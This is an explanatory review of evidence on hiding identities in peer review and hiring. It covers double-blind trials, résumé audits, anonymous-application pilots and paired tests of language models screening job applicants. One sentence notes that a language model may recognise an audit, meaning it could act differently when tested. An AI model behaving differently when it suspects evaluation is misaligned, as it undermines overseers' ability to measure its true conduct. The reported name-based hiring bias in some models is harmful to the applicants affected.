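Hiding names has had little measurable effect on women's chances in the randomised trials. Blank found no significant difference between men and women, but the trial could easily have missed one because women had written only 150 of the 1,223 papers analysed (Tvrznikova, 2018, *Case for the double-blind peer review*). At WSDM, having a woman among the authors multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78, with an uncertainty range from 0.55 (a serious penalty) to 1.11 (a slight advantage).

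Tomkins and colleagues then combined their figure with earlier ones and concluded that the bias against women was significant overall. That conclusion is shaky. Seven of the eleven estimates they list come from a single study by Budden and colleagues, which found that the share of papers with a woman as first author rose after the journal *Behavioral Ecology* adopted double-blind review in 2001. Webb and colleagues later showed that the share also rose at comparable journals that kept their old rules.

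The largest trial, run by *Functional Ecology* from 2019 to 2022, found that authors' country affected how their papers fared, but found no effect of gender. The journal randomised 3,739 submissions and sent 1,432 of them out for review. Every author had to submit anonymously, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to half of the manuscripts, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports that papers from richer countries and from countries where people speak better English fared much better, but only when reviewers could see who had written them. Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, adds that authors from richer countries scored lower when the journal hid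 their names, while authors from poorer countries scored about the same either way. Women did as well as men, or slightly better, under both systems.

Bastian has doubts about the size of this effect. All three researchers were editors at the journal they were studying, and Bastian could find no analysis plan written in advance. The trial's main outcome counted "rejected, but you may submit a new version" as a success along with an invitation to revise. When the two were separated, one of the results on prestige was no longer significant for invitations to revise. The trial also measured success after the first round of review and did not follow papers to publication, though authors care about the final decision. Bastian sees some signs that the editors' decisions restored part of the bias that blind review had removed. These problems don't make the basic finding implausible.

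Country effects vary between fields. In Blank's trial, foreign authors did better when referees could see their names, the opposite of what a bias towards Americans would produce. At WSDM, American papers and papers from the reviewer's own country had no detectable advantage.

One large trial has examined race. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 400 old applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar careers and original scores, and 400 randomly chosen applications from white scientists. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each. Three new reviewers scored the original and three others scored the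 redacted copy, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction cut the gap by about half, entirely because white applicants scored worse. However, Nakamura and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether redaction affected the two matched groups differently, and it gave a p-value of 0.17. If redaction affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still appear about 17% of the time. The comparison with the random group was significant. Nakamura and colleagues argue that readers should look at the similar pattern in both comparisons instead of the p-values, but the comparisons are not independent because both use the same 400 Black applicants.

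It is also unclear whether reviewers were reacting to race, since the forms do not state it. Even with the originals, reviewers took 36% of the Black applicants to be white. After adjustment for other factors, applicants whom reviewers believed to be Black scored slightly better, perhaps because some reviewers suspected the purpose of the study. Reviewers may also have suspected the purpose of another experiment, which put white-sounding and Black-sounding names on grant applications and found little or no bias. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* objects that the experimenters did not systematically check for this. The same problem arises when a language model recognises an audit.

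Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the white applicants' lower scores. Redaction may have removed undeserved credit that these applicants got from their names and institutions, or it may have damaged their applications. A leader in some technique might describe it briefly and rely on their reputation for the rest, and the established scientists who can do this are disproportionately white. The NIH trial can't separate these explanations, because the applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were. *Functional Ecology* largely avoided this problem by having every author write anonymously, and scores still fell when the title page was missing. So removing undeserved credit can lower scores on its own, though a grant depends more than an ecology paper does on who will do the work, and NIH tells its reviewers to assess the investigator.

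In both cases, hiding identity lowered one group's scores without raising the other's. Whether the other group benefits depends on how grants or publications are awarded. NIH has a limited budget, so when white applicants' scores get worse, Black applicants move up the ranking. A journal that publishes everything above a fixed standard would publish fewer papers from the group whose scores fell and no more from the other.

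### When a conference changes its rules

Most journals and conferences change their review policy without running a trial, so researchers compare the years before and after. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Sun and colleagues analysed 5,027 papers submitted between 2017 and 2020, and ranked them by how often other researchers had cited their authors. The top third received lower scores in 2018 than in 2017, while the scores of the other two thirds did not change significantly. As a check, they compared 2018 with 2019, both double-blind years, and found no change in any group.

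The drop had no detectable effect on which papers were accepted. Sun and colleagues suggest that most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted without the bonus. This is plausible, since about half of all papers in those years counted as accepted under their definition.

Sun and colleagues' evidence that blinding lowered the scores of prestigious authors in particular is weaker than it looks. A significant drop in one group and no significant drop in another does not establish that the groups differ, because the second drop may be nearly as large but harder to detect. A regression that tested directly for a difference found no significant one (p = 0.68). Sun and colleagues reply that the regression assumed a straight-line relation between prestige and scores and could have missed an effect confined to the most prestigious authors. That may be right, but they split the papers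 into thirds only after seeing the regression result. Shah cites another analysis of the same switch to blinded review, by Manzoor and Shah, which found a bias towards top-ranked institutions.

Comparisons of this kind cannot rule out that something else changed in the same year. A conference that announces double-blind review may attract different authors or recruit different reviewers, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The results can also depend on the choice of statistics. Two teams used the same data to study the switch at SIGMOD, a database conference. One found that senior authors did as well as before, and the other, using a more standard test, found the opposite.

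In 2020 ICLR made a second change that may have mattered more, replacing its ten-point rating scale with one that had only four possible scores. A paper ranked ten percentiles lower in prestige was about 3 percentage points less likely to be accepted under the old scale, and about 1.8 percentage points less likely under the new one. On a ten-point scale, a reviewer can add a point for a familiar name without changing the verdict, which is harder to do with only four scores. This is also a before-and-after comparison and has the same weakness.

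Comparing different conferences in the same period avoids the problem of differences between years. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers had fewer papers at single-blind conferences, after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review rules, and one that welcomes outsiders may also be more inclined to hide authors' names, which could explain some of the difference.

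In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that many AI conferences use for reviewing, revealed who had written and reviewed papers at several of them. Some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate its effects using more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference was officially double-blind, but many authors had already posted their papers on arXiv, a public preprint site. Zhao and colleagues treated papers posted before reviewing began as open and those not posted until after the decisions as blind.

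Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but slightly more in the open group. The difference in the rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. It was significant when prestige was averaged over a paper's authors or taken from the most prestigious one, but not when it was based on the first author alone. Reputation mattered most for borderline papers. It hardly changed the chance of a very low or very high rating, which fits the 2018 finding that prestigious authors could lose points without losing their place.

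The comparison is limited because authors chose whether to post early, and those who did came from higher-ranked universities on average. If well-known groups post their strongest work early and others post whatever is ready, the open group will have a steeper slope even if no reviewer looks anyone up. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound. That seems too strong, because many reviewers of the "open" papers will never have seen the preprint, which lowers the estimate. The team also ran an experiment with language models as reviewers, which keeps the paper fixed but doesn't measure how people behave.

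### Reviewers who guess, and preprints

Reviewers can sometimes identify a paper's author even when the title page is removed. At *Functional Ecology*, about 60% of the reviewers who received an anonymous paper said they knew or suspected who had written it, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Fox reports that they relied on the study site, species, methods and references.

Rates elsewhere are mostly lower. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, 42% of reviewers correctly identified the authors, according to Bastian. At NIH, reviewers of redacted applications correctly named the applicant or the research group 22% of the time. Shah asked reviewers at ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, whether they knew who had written the papers. Of the 451 reviews analysed, 24% came from people who said they knew, 19% from people with a reasonable guess and 56% from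 people with no idea. The rates differ partly because reviewers were asked different questions, and suspecting an author is easier than naming one. Shah also cites a study of seven biomedical journals in which anonymity failed more often when the reviewer had done more research.

Anonymity can change verdicts even when some reviewers identify the author, as it did at *Functional Ecology*. The average effect there includes those reviewers, so the effect on the rest may well be larger. At NIH, however, excluding the reviews by people who had correctly identified the applicant barely changed the results. One possible reason is that a reviewer who works out the author from the references has already read much of the paper, while one who sees a famous name on the title page reads everything after it with that name in mind.

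At ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers scored papers without being told who wrote them, then saw the names and could revise their scores. Only 7.1% changed their overall score, and the changes had no detectable relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Some of the changes had causes other than the names, since reviewers who already knew who the authors were revised their scores nearly as often as those who had no idea. Names may still influence scores in theoretical computer science, because these reviewers had already committed themselves and knew that the organisers would study any changes. But the result does suggest that a conference can reveal names late, for example to check for conflicts of interest, without losing much of the benefit of hiding them.

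Preprints make authors' names easier to find. Shah cites figures from NeurIPS 2019 (the conference formerly called NIPS), where authors had posted slightly more than half of the submissions on arXiv. For 21% of those, or only about one submission in nine overall, at least one reviewer had seen the preprint. In a different study, though, over a third of reviewers at two leading conferences admitted to searching for their assigned paper online. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, two decades after Blank's trial, partly because it had become hard to keep authors anonymous.

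It is less clear that preprints change decisions. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) looked at about 5,000 submissions to ICLR in 2019 and 2020, when reviewing was double-blind. Among the best-known authors, papers posted before or during review had a higher acceptance rate than other papers. Among the least-known authors, papers posted early tended to have a lower rate. Reviewers finding the names would produce this pattern, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues stress that it is only a correlation, and famous authors may post their best papers. Zhao and colleagues cite a later study of five years of ICLR that tried to isolate the effect of posting early and found it was small and about the same whatever the authors' reputation.

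A preprint in effect lets authors opt out of anonymity, and some journals explicitly let authors choose whether to be anonymous. Fox argues that optional anonymity can't do much good, because the authors who gain most from being named are the least likely to hide their names. In studies that Shah cites, only 12% of authors chose anonymity at the *Nature* journals and 22% at a group of physics journals. Yet at the physics journals the option raised the acceptance rate of less prestigious authors' papers by 5.6%, so a voluntary policy may help these authors somewhat even when famous authors remain named.

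### Whether blind reviewers choose better papers

Almost all of these trials measured whether hiding authors' names changed reviewers' verdicts. Journal editors also want to know whether it leads them to publish better papers, and they can't learn that from the reviewers' scores. It could arguably lead them to publish worse ones. Shah reports that some theoretical computer scientists want to see names because a proof can be too long to check in full, and an author's record helps them decide how far to trust it. None of the trials tested whether reviewers who use names this way make fewer mistakes.

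Some researchers have graded the quality of the reviews, although a thorough review can still make the wrong recommendation. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a 1990 trial at a medical journal, found that reviews of blinded manuscripts scored 3.5 out of 5, against 3.1 for unblinded ones. A later trial across several journals found no difference, and pooled analyses of the larger medical trials found no effect on review quality or the rejection rate, though with a wide margin of error.

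Agreement between reviewers is also a poor guide to how well a review process works. Sun and colleagues found that ICLR's reviewers disagreed more after the switch to double-blind review, and they suggest that authors' names had given reviewers an easy shared cue. Two reviewers who both defer to a famous author will agree whether or not the paper is good.

Sun and colleagues also made the most direct attempt to measure how well blind reviewers select papers. If blind reviewers are better at spotting weak papers, the papers they reject should be less important. They counted citations in the two years after each rejected paper first appeared and found that papers rejected in 2018, under double-blind review, had significantly fewer than papers rejected in 2017. But they note that novel work often takes longer to attract citations, so blind reviewers may have been harsher on unusual ideas that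 a famous author's name would previously have helped get accepted.

Another explanation is that authors changed when they released their papers. The share of papers that first appeared after the conference announced its decisions rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. Sun and colleagues chose not to compare the accepted papers because a paper that is already accepted when it first appears has an early advantage in citations. The shift may have had the opposite effect on rejected papers, since a paper that first appears after its rejection, with its reviews open for anyone to read, may draw less attention than one that circulated before the decision. If so, citations of rejected papers would have fallen even if the reviewers had rejected exactly the same papers.

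A longer citation record would help with some of this, but citations are an imperfect test of blind review because people who cite a paper can see who wrote it. If a famous name attracts both citations and good reviews, reviewers who favour famous authors will appear to have chosen well.

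## Field experiments with names on job applications

Hiring is harder to keep anonymous than journal review because employers usually want to meet people before hiring them. Anonymity therefore tends to cover only the first stage, when someone reads the applications and decides whom to interview. Economists have studied that stage by sending employers invented applications under different names to test whether the names matter, and by removing names from real applications to find out who benefits.

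### Building an audit

For the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job websites. They deleted the names and contact details, then adapted the Boston résumés for use in Chicago and the Chicago résumés for use in Boston. To choose new names, they searched Massachusetts birth records for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't think of them as Black names, although both were distinctively Black in the birth records.

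Bertrand and Mullainathan usually answered each newspaper advertisement with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The same résumé therefore reached some employers under the name Emily and others under the name Lakisha, so an average difference in callbacks could come only from the names.

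Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out 4,870 fictitious résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. At those rates, a white applicant has to answer about 10 advertisements for each callback, and a Black applicant about 15. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight extra years of experience would.

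Stronger résumés raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but by only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. When Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked the résumés with a statistical formula instead of their own judgment, stronger résumés clearly helped Black applicants too, though still less than they helped white applicants.

Names can also signal social class, so Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class instead of race. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose that name. They concede that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many Black Americans have names that don't reveal their race.

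Kline, Rose and Walters studied individual companies in a much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, with up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name. Across 83,643 applications, firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

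Adjusted for the other details on the résumés, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. Much of the difference from the earlier audit's 50% comes from the higher contact rate, since the gap in percentage points fell only from 3.2 to 2.1. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large firms may discriminate less than the smaller employers in most audits.

The racial gap in contacts varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women received contacts equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others women. Racial gaps were much smaller at firms where the calls came from a few central phone numbers. Centralising recruitment may therefore reduce bias, although firms that do so probably differ in other ways too.

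### From a market to one employer

Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method designed to limit false accusations to about 5% of the list. They could do this because they had sent each firm hundreds of applications. They also estimated that employers discriminated by race in at least 7% of all the jobs in the experiment, but they couldn't identify which jobs from this estimate.

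A typical audit sends each employer far fewer applications. Suppose an employer receives two from white applicants and two from Black applicants, and calls back only the two white ones. This could happen without discrimination. If the names made no difference, any two of the four applicants would be equally likely to get the calls. There are six possible pairs, so a fair employer who calls two people will pick both white applicants one time in six.

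Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how results from other employers can sharpen the judgment. They define a job as discriminatory if its long-run chance of calling back a Black applicant differs from its chance of calling back a white one. Using the Bertrand and Mullainathan data, they estimate that at most 56% of the jobs that called back two of the four applicants were treating both races alike. In 34% of the jobs with two callbacks, both calls went to white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such an employer was treating both races alike is at most

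(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 27%.

A regulator might reasonably investigate an employer on that basis, but punishing one would be unfair. Sending more applications helps, but Kline and Walters calculate that even with ten per job, a regulator could correctly identify only 7% to 10% of discriminating employers while accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others.

Even a very large audit can't show why an employer ignored a particular applicant. In the Bertrand and Mullainathan study, 83% of advertisements produced no callbacks. Some of those employers may well discriminate, but would have passed over the four applicants they were sent under any name. Audits also measure only callbacks, so they don't show who would have got the job, or at what wage.

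The type of job may matter as well as the employer. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates across the United States in 2016 and 2017. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. Braun and colleagues suggest that employers can check an office worker's skills with a test or certificate, while judging who would make a good manager leaves more room for prejudice.

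The researchers tested the idea by adding credentials to some applications at random. In jobs with more checkable requirements, an internship in sales narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. Either credential would have been enough to close the gap. In jobs that depended more on judgment, the same credentials did not help the other applicants more than they helped white men.

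This explanation is appealing but unsettled. The experiment assigned credentials at random, but not which jobs depended on judgment, so another feature of those jobs could be responsible. The result also fits poorly with the older audit, where many of the jobs were clerical and stronger résumés widened the gap. Kline and colleagues found that differences between job titles were indistinguishable from noise once they accounted for the firm.

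### The French trial

If some applicants lose interviews because of their names, removing the names looks like the natural remedy. France passed a law in 2006 that required anonymous applications, but never enforced it. In 2009 the government decided to test the idea instead, with help from Pôle Emploi, the public employment service. The fullest account of the design here is J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*, a summary from a network of economists who run randomised trials.

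Employers could ask Pôle Emploi to pick suitable candidates for a vacancy. The researchers invited every firm that used this service, had more than 50 employees and was offering a job lasting more than three months. Of these firms, 62% agreed, 1,005 in all. An agent chose candidates who had the required skills, and a lottery then determined whether the firm received their résumés in the usual form or anonymously. The anonymous version left out the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The results cover 1,268 candidates for 598 vacancies.

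With ordinary résumés, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview. With anonymous résumés, the gap was 13 points. The hiring gap also grew, by 3.7 points. Anonymity changed whom firms chose, but they interviewed and hired as many people as before, and recruitment took no longer.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations. The first is that firms chose whether to take part. A firm that avoids minority candidates has little reason to volunteer for a scheme that would stop it, while a firm that likes to hire them may see no reason to refuse. Under the ordinary procedure, the volunteers interviewed and hired more minority candidates than the firms that refused, though the two groups looked alike in many other respects. Since the volunteers had little prejudice against minority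 candidates, anonymous résumés could do little to help those candidates and could easily remove an advantage they had.

The other explanation is that participating firms used the names to make allowances for minority candidates, giving less weight to gaps in their work history and other bad signs. The firms may have reasoned that these candidates have a harder time finding work. Employers can't make such allowances when they don't know who the candidate is.

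Such an allowance need not be a favour. Suppose, to invent some figures, that half of the candidates in each group would do the job well. Among majority candidates, 10% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones have a long gap in their work history. Among minority candidates the figures are 30% and 45%, because other employers have turned good people away. An employer who sees a gap should then put the chance that the candidate is good at

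0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25% for a majority candidate, and

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40% for a minority candidate.

If four in five candidates belong to the majority, an employer who can't see each candidate's group should put the chance at about 30% for everyone. Anonymity lowers the minority candidate's estimated chance by ten points and makes the employer's estimate less accurate.

The two explanations complement each other. Self-selection would explain why the trial contained so many sympathetic firms, and the lost allowance would explain how anonymity hurt minority candidates at those firms. It is harder to tell whether the firms were making an accurate correction, as in the example, or deliberately giving minority candidates a better chance, because interview and hiring rates look the same in both cases. The trial also removed eight details at once, so the name may not have been the most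 important. An employer could have made allowances for someone's address or children.

The trial shows that anonymous applications may harm the people they are meant to help, but it is weak evidence about a law that would bind every employer. The 38% of firms that refused to take part were less welcoming to minority candidates, and nobody knows how anonymity would have affected their hiring. Behaghel and colleagues thought a compulsory scheme might have turned out differently.

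### The Australian exercise

In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) report a trial by the Australian government's behavioural economics team. The team asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to imagine filling a senior post and to shortlist five candidates from the same 16 invented CVs. One group saw numbers instead of names. The other two saw names, with the sexes reversed between them, so that Gary Richards in one group was Wendy Richards in the other.

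Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the anonymous version, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist one with a man's name. They were 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify them, and 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women. The largest effect was for the Indigenous woman, at 22.2%, which was also the only statistically significant result for an individual minority candidate.

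Anonymity would therefore have slightly reduced the number of women on these shortlists, and Hiscox and colleagues concluded that the public service should be cautious about adopting it. But the effect varied among reviewers. Human resources staff were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them, while reviewers in some agencies showed no significant preference for women or minorities. Hiscox and colleagues acknowledged that anonymity might suit some of these agencies.

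The reviewers knew that they were in a study and that nobody would get the job, so favouring an underrepresented candidate had no consequences for them, and some may have wanted to look fair. Hiscox and colleagues found that leaving out the few people who might have guessed the purpose didn't change the results. In a later survey, the volunteers' attitudes to diversity matched those of other staff at their level. Neither check shows how the same people would behave when filling a real vacancy in their own team. The exercise also ended with the shortlist, so it provides no evidence about interviews or hiring.

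### Anonymous hiring in two Nordic cities

In Gothenburg, parts of the city administration used anonymous applications while others didn't. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, compared how applicants' chances changed in each. Under the anonymous procedure, women and people of non-Western origin both became more likely to reach an interview, but only women became more likely to get a job offer.

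Anonymity may have delayed discrimination against immigrants until the interview, where the employer could see and hear them. Eurofound, an EU agency, raises this possibility but warns that the estimates are too uncertain to confirm it or rule it out. If few of the additional interviewees would have got the job even without discrimination, the gain in offers would be small and easy to miss.

In 2020, Helsinki tested anonymous hiring for 13 job titles, including youth workers and administrative assistants. The city told managers to select interviewees from summaries that left out each applicant's name, address, age, language skills and place of education. Managers received the full applications after they had sent the invitations. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) measured how the gap between applicants with foreign-sounding and Finnish-sounding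 names changed in these jobs, then subtracted the change in the city's other jobs over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes citywide trends, provided that the gap in the chosen jobs would have changed like the gap in other jobs without the pilot.

Before the pilot, 4.0% of applicants with foreign-sounding first names got an interview for the chosen jobs, compared with 8.3% of other applicants. Kanninen and colleagues estimate that the pilot raised the first group's relative chances of an interview by 4.9 percentage points, enough to close the gap. This estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Their estimate for hiring is larger, at 7.2 points, and clearly significant. They detected no change in interviews or hires for women.

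The pilot probably did help foreign applicants get hired, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. The estimated effect is larger than the original gap in hiring, which was only 4.3 points, even though managers saw every name before the interviews. The pilot also produced only 62 recorded hires, and the city's records were more likely to omit who got the job for pilot openings. When Kanninen and colleagues identified foreign applicants in other ways, such as by first language or surname, the estimate fell to between 2.6 and 4.6 points.

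Only 44 of the 99 openings in the pilot were verifiably anonymous, partly because staff had to remove the details by hand and didn't always have time. Kanninen and colleagues included all 99 in their analysis, which avoids bias from managers choosing when to comply. If the other 55 openings were not anonymous, the effect where the city did remove the details was probably larger than the average across all 99.

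Anonymity can also change who applies, an effect that audits with invented applicants can't measure. Openings in the pilot attracted about six more applicants each, and the share of women rose by about 6 percentage points. The share of applicants with foreign-sounding names did not rise, and may have fallen by about 3 points. Perhaps some people took the announcement as a sign that the city had a problem with discrimination.

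Some employers worry that they will hire worse workers if they know less about the applicants. In Helsinki, people hired for the pilot jobs earned about as much in their first months as people hired in the usual way, and stayed about as long. This is mildly reassuring, but the samples are too small to rule out a meaningful difference, and pay and length of stay are rough measures of how well someone works.

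In 2021 Helsinki let managers decide whether to hide names. Those who hid them were younger than other managers, more often men and more often native Finnish speakers. During the compulsory pilot, these traits had not predicted which openings were anonymous. The change supports one part of the French explanation, that volunteers for anonymity are an unusual group. But Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of prejudice, so they couldn't tell whether the volunteers were the least prejudiced managers.

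### Hiding a criminal record

Many American cities and states forbid employers to ask about criminal records on the application form. The policy is known as "ban the box", after the box that applicants had to tick. Its supporters hope that employers will consider people with records on their merits. But employers who can no longer ask may use an applicant's race to guess whether they have a record.

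Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of applicants from one racial group and 5% from another have a criminal record. With the box on the form, people without a record can say so, and concern about records gives the employer no reason to treat the two groups differently. Without the box, an employer who wants to avoid people with records may assume that everyone in the first group has a 20% chance of having one. Applicants in that group who have no record lose the most.

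Two American studies from 2018 examined rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent employers invented applications before and after the rules took effect, and found that the racial gap in callbacks widened at employers that had removed the question. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that young Black men without a degree became less likely to have a job. Kanninen and colleagues cite this research as some evidence that employers who lose one piece of information turn to a less informative one.

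Stan Veuger and Daniel Shoag, however, argue in a 2019 paper that the policy helps high-crime neighbourhoods. The findings may be compatible, because the same rule can help people with records and hurt their neighbours without records. The net effect on a neighbourhood depends on how many of each live there. The racial gap alone therefore doesn't show that the policy has helped nobody.

Employers can still see signs of race when ban-the-box rules hide an applicant's criminal record, and they could still see career gaps when the French trial hid applicants' identities. In both cases, employers had to give more weight to the information they still had. Hiding both the criminal record and the name would block the most direct way to guess at a record, though employers might still make a cruder guess from an address or a school.

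### When anonymity helped

The trials differ in what employers were doing before anyone hid the names, and in who decided to hide them.

| Trial | Who chose anonymity | Effect on interviews or shortlists | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Firms volunteered, then a lottery | Minority gap grew by 10.7 points | Minority gap grew by 3.7 points |
| Australia | Researchers, in an exercise | Women and minorities lost a little | Not measured |
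| Gothenburg | Parts of the city administration | Women and non-Western applicants gained | Women gained, immigrants did not |
| Helsinki | The city, for 13 job titles | Foreign-named applicants gained about 5 points | Foreign-named applicants gained about 7 points |

Anonymous applications helped most clearly where members of a group had been losing interviews because of their names. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that the policy can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high. An audit of a whole labour market can't show whether it is high at one employer, since the firms in the large American audit ranged from severe bias to almost none. Where employers already favour the group, as the Australian reviewers did, anonymity removes that advantage.

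The applications have to be comparable, since career gaps stay visible after names are removed. An agent had already screened the French firms' candidates for the required skills, and a 13-point gap still appeared when the names were removed. An employer who uses anonymous applications and still wants to allow for interrupted careers would have to make the same allowance for everyone, for instance by ignoring gaps below a certain length.

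Extra interviews do little for applicants if interviewers then reject them because of the identity that anonymity had hidden. Immigrant applicants in Gothenburg may have had this problem, while foreign-named applicants in Helsinki apparently didn't. The interviewers or the jobs may explain the difference, but so may chance, since both estimates are imprecise.

Whether employers are required to take part probably matters too, because the most prejudiced employers have the least reason to volunteer. The contrast between France and Helsinki fits that view but doesn't prove it, because the trials differed in other ways. The French trial involved firms and the Helsinki trial a city government, they took place a decade apart, and Helsinki left out jobs it struggled to fill, such as nursing. An employer unsure which result to expect could copy part of the Australian design and have some of its recruiters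 read the same applications without names before it changes the rules for everyone.

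## Paired tests in which the model judges another person's work or application

Because a language model starts afresh with each request, researchers can give it the same application or manuscript thousands of times and change only the name. In hiring, these tests have produced conflicting results about which groups models favour. Results are more consistent for scientific papers, where most tests show that models favour famous authors and well-known universities.

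### Yes or no to a job applicant

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' audit of large American employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers gave 14 models one candidate at a time and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

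GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, returned yes for only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, both candidates got the same answer. The net gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 186, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

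The 2.12-point gap is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. Because the model rejected so few applicants, the gap means that it rejected those with Black-sounding names roughly a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names. An employer who could accept only one applicant in ten would have to set a much higher bar, and the gap could then be quite different.

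None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, although the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Six of the 14 models appear below. A positive gap means the model favoured white-sounding names.

| Model | Yes to white-sounding name only | Yes to Black-sounding name only | Net gap (points) | Flip rate |
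|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-5.4 mini has almost no net gap, yet it changed more verdicts than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It may favour different groups in different jobs, with the effects cancelling out, or its answers may be unstable whenever any detail changes. Gao and colleagues did not include a control that swapped one white-sounding name for another, which would have helped to separate these explanations, so the net gaps are safer evidence than the flip rates.

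The same method gave similar results for gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 other models, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two showed no significant gap. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt. A change of names is unlikely to triple the approval rate, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

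### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models. In their view, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for white applicants found in its training text, and developers' later training pushed newer models towards minority applicants and then towards neutrality. This could be right, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a generation. Models of the same generation also differ considerably. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, and the smaller favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points while the larger showed no significant gap.

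An earlier audit is harder to reconcile with the theory. Gaebler and colleagues used the 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the names, pronouns and titles. They also replaced the applicant's college, which might have hinted at race, with one chosen at random from three comparable Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then summarised each candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

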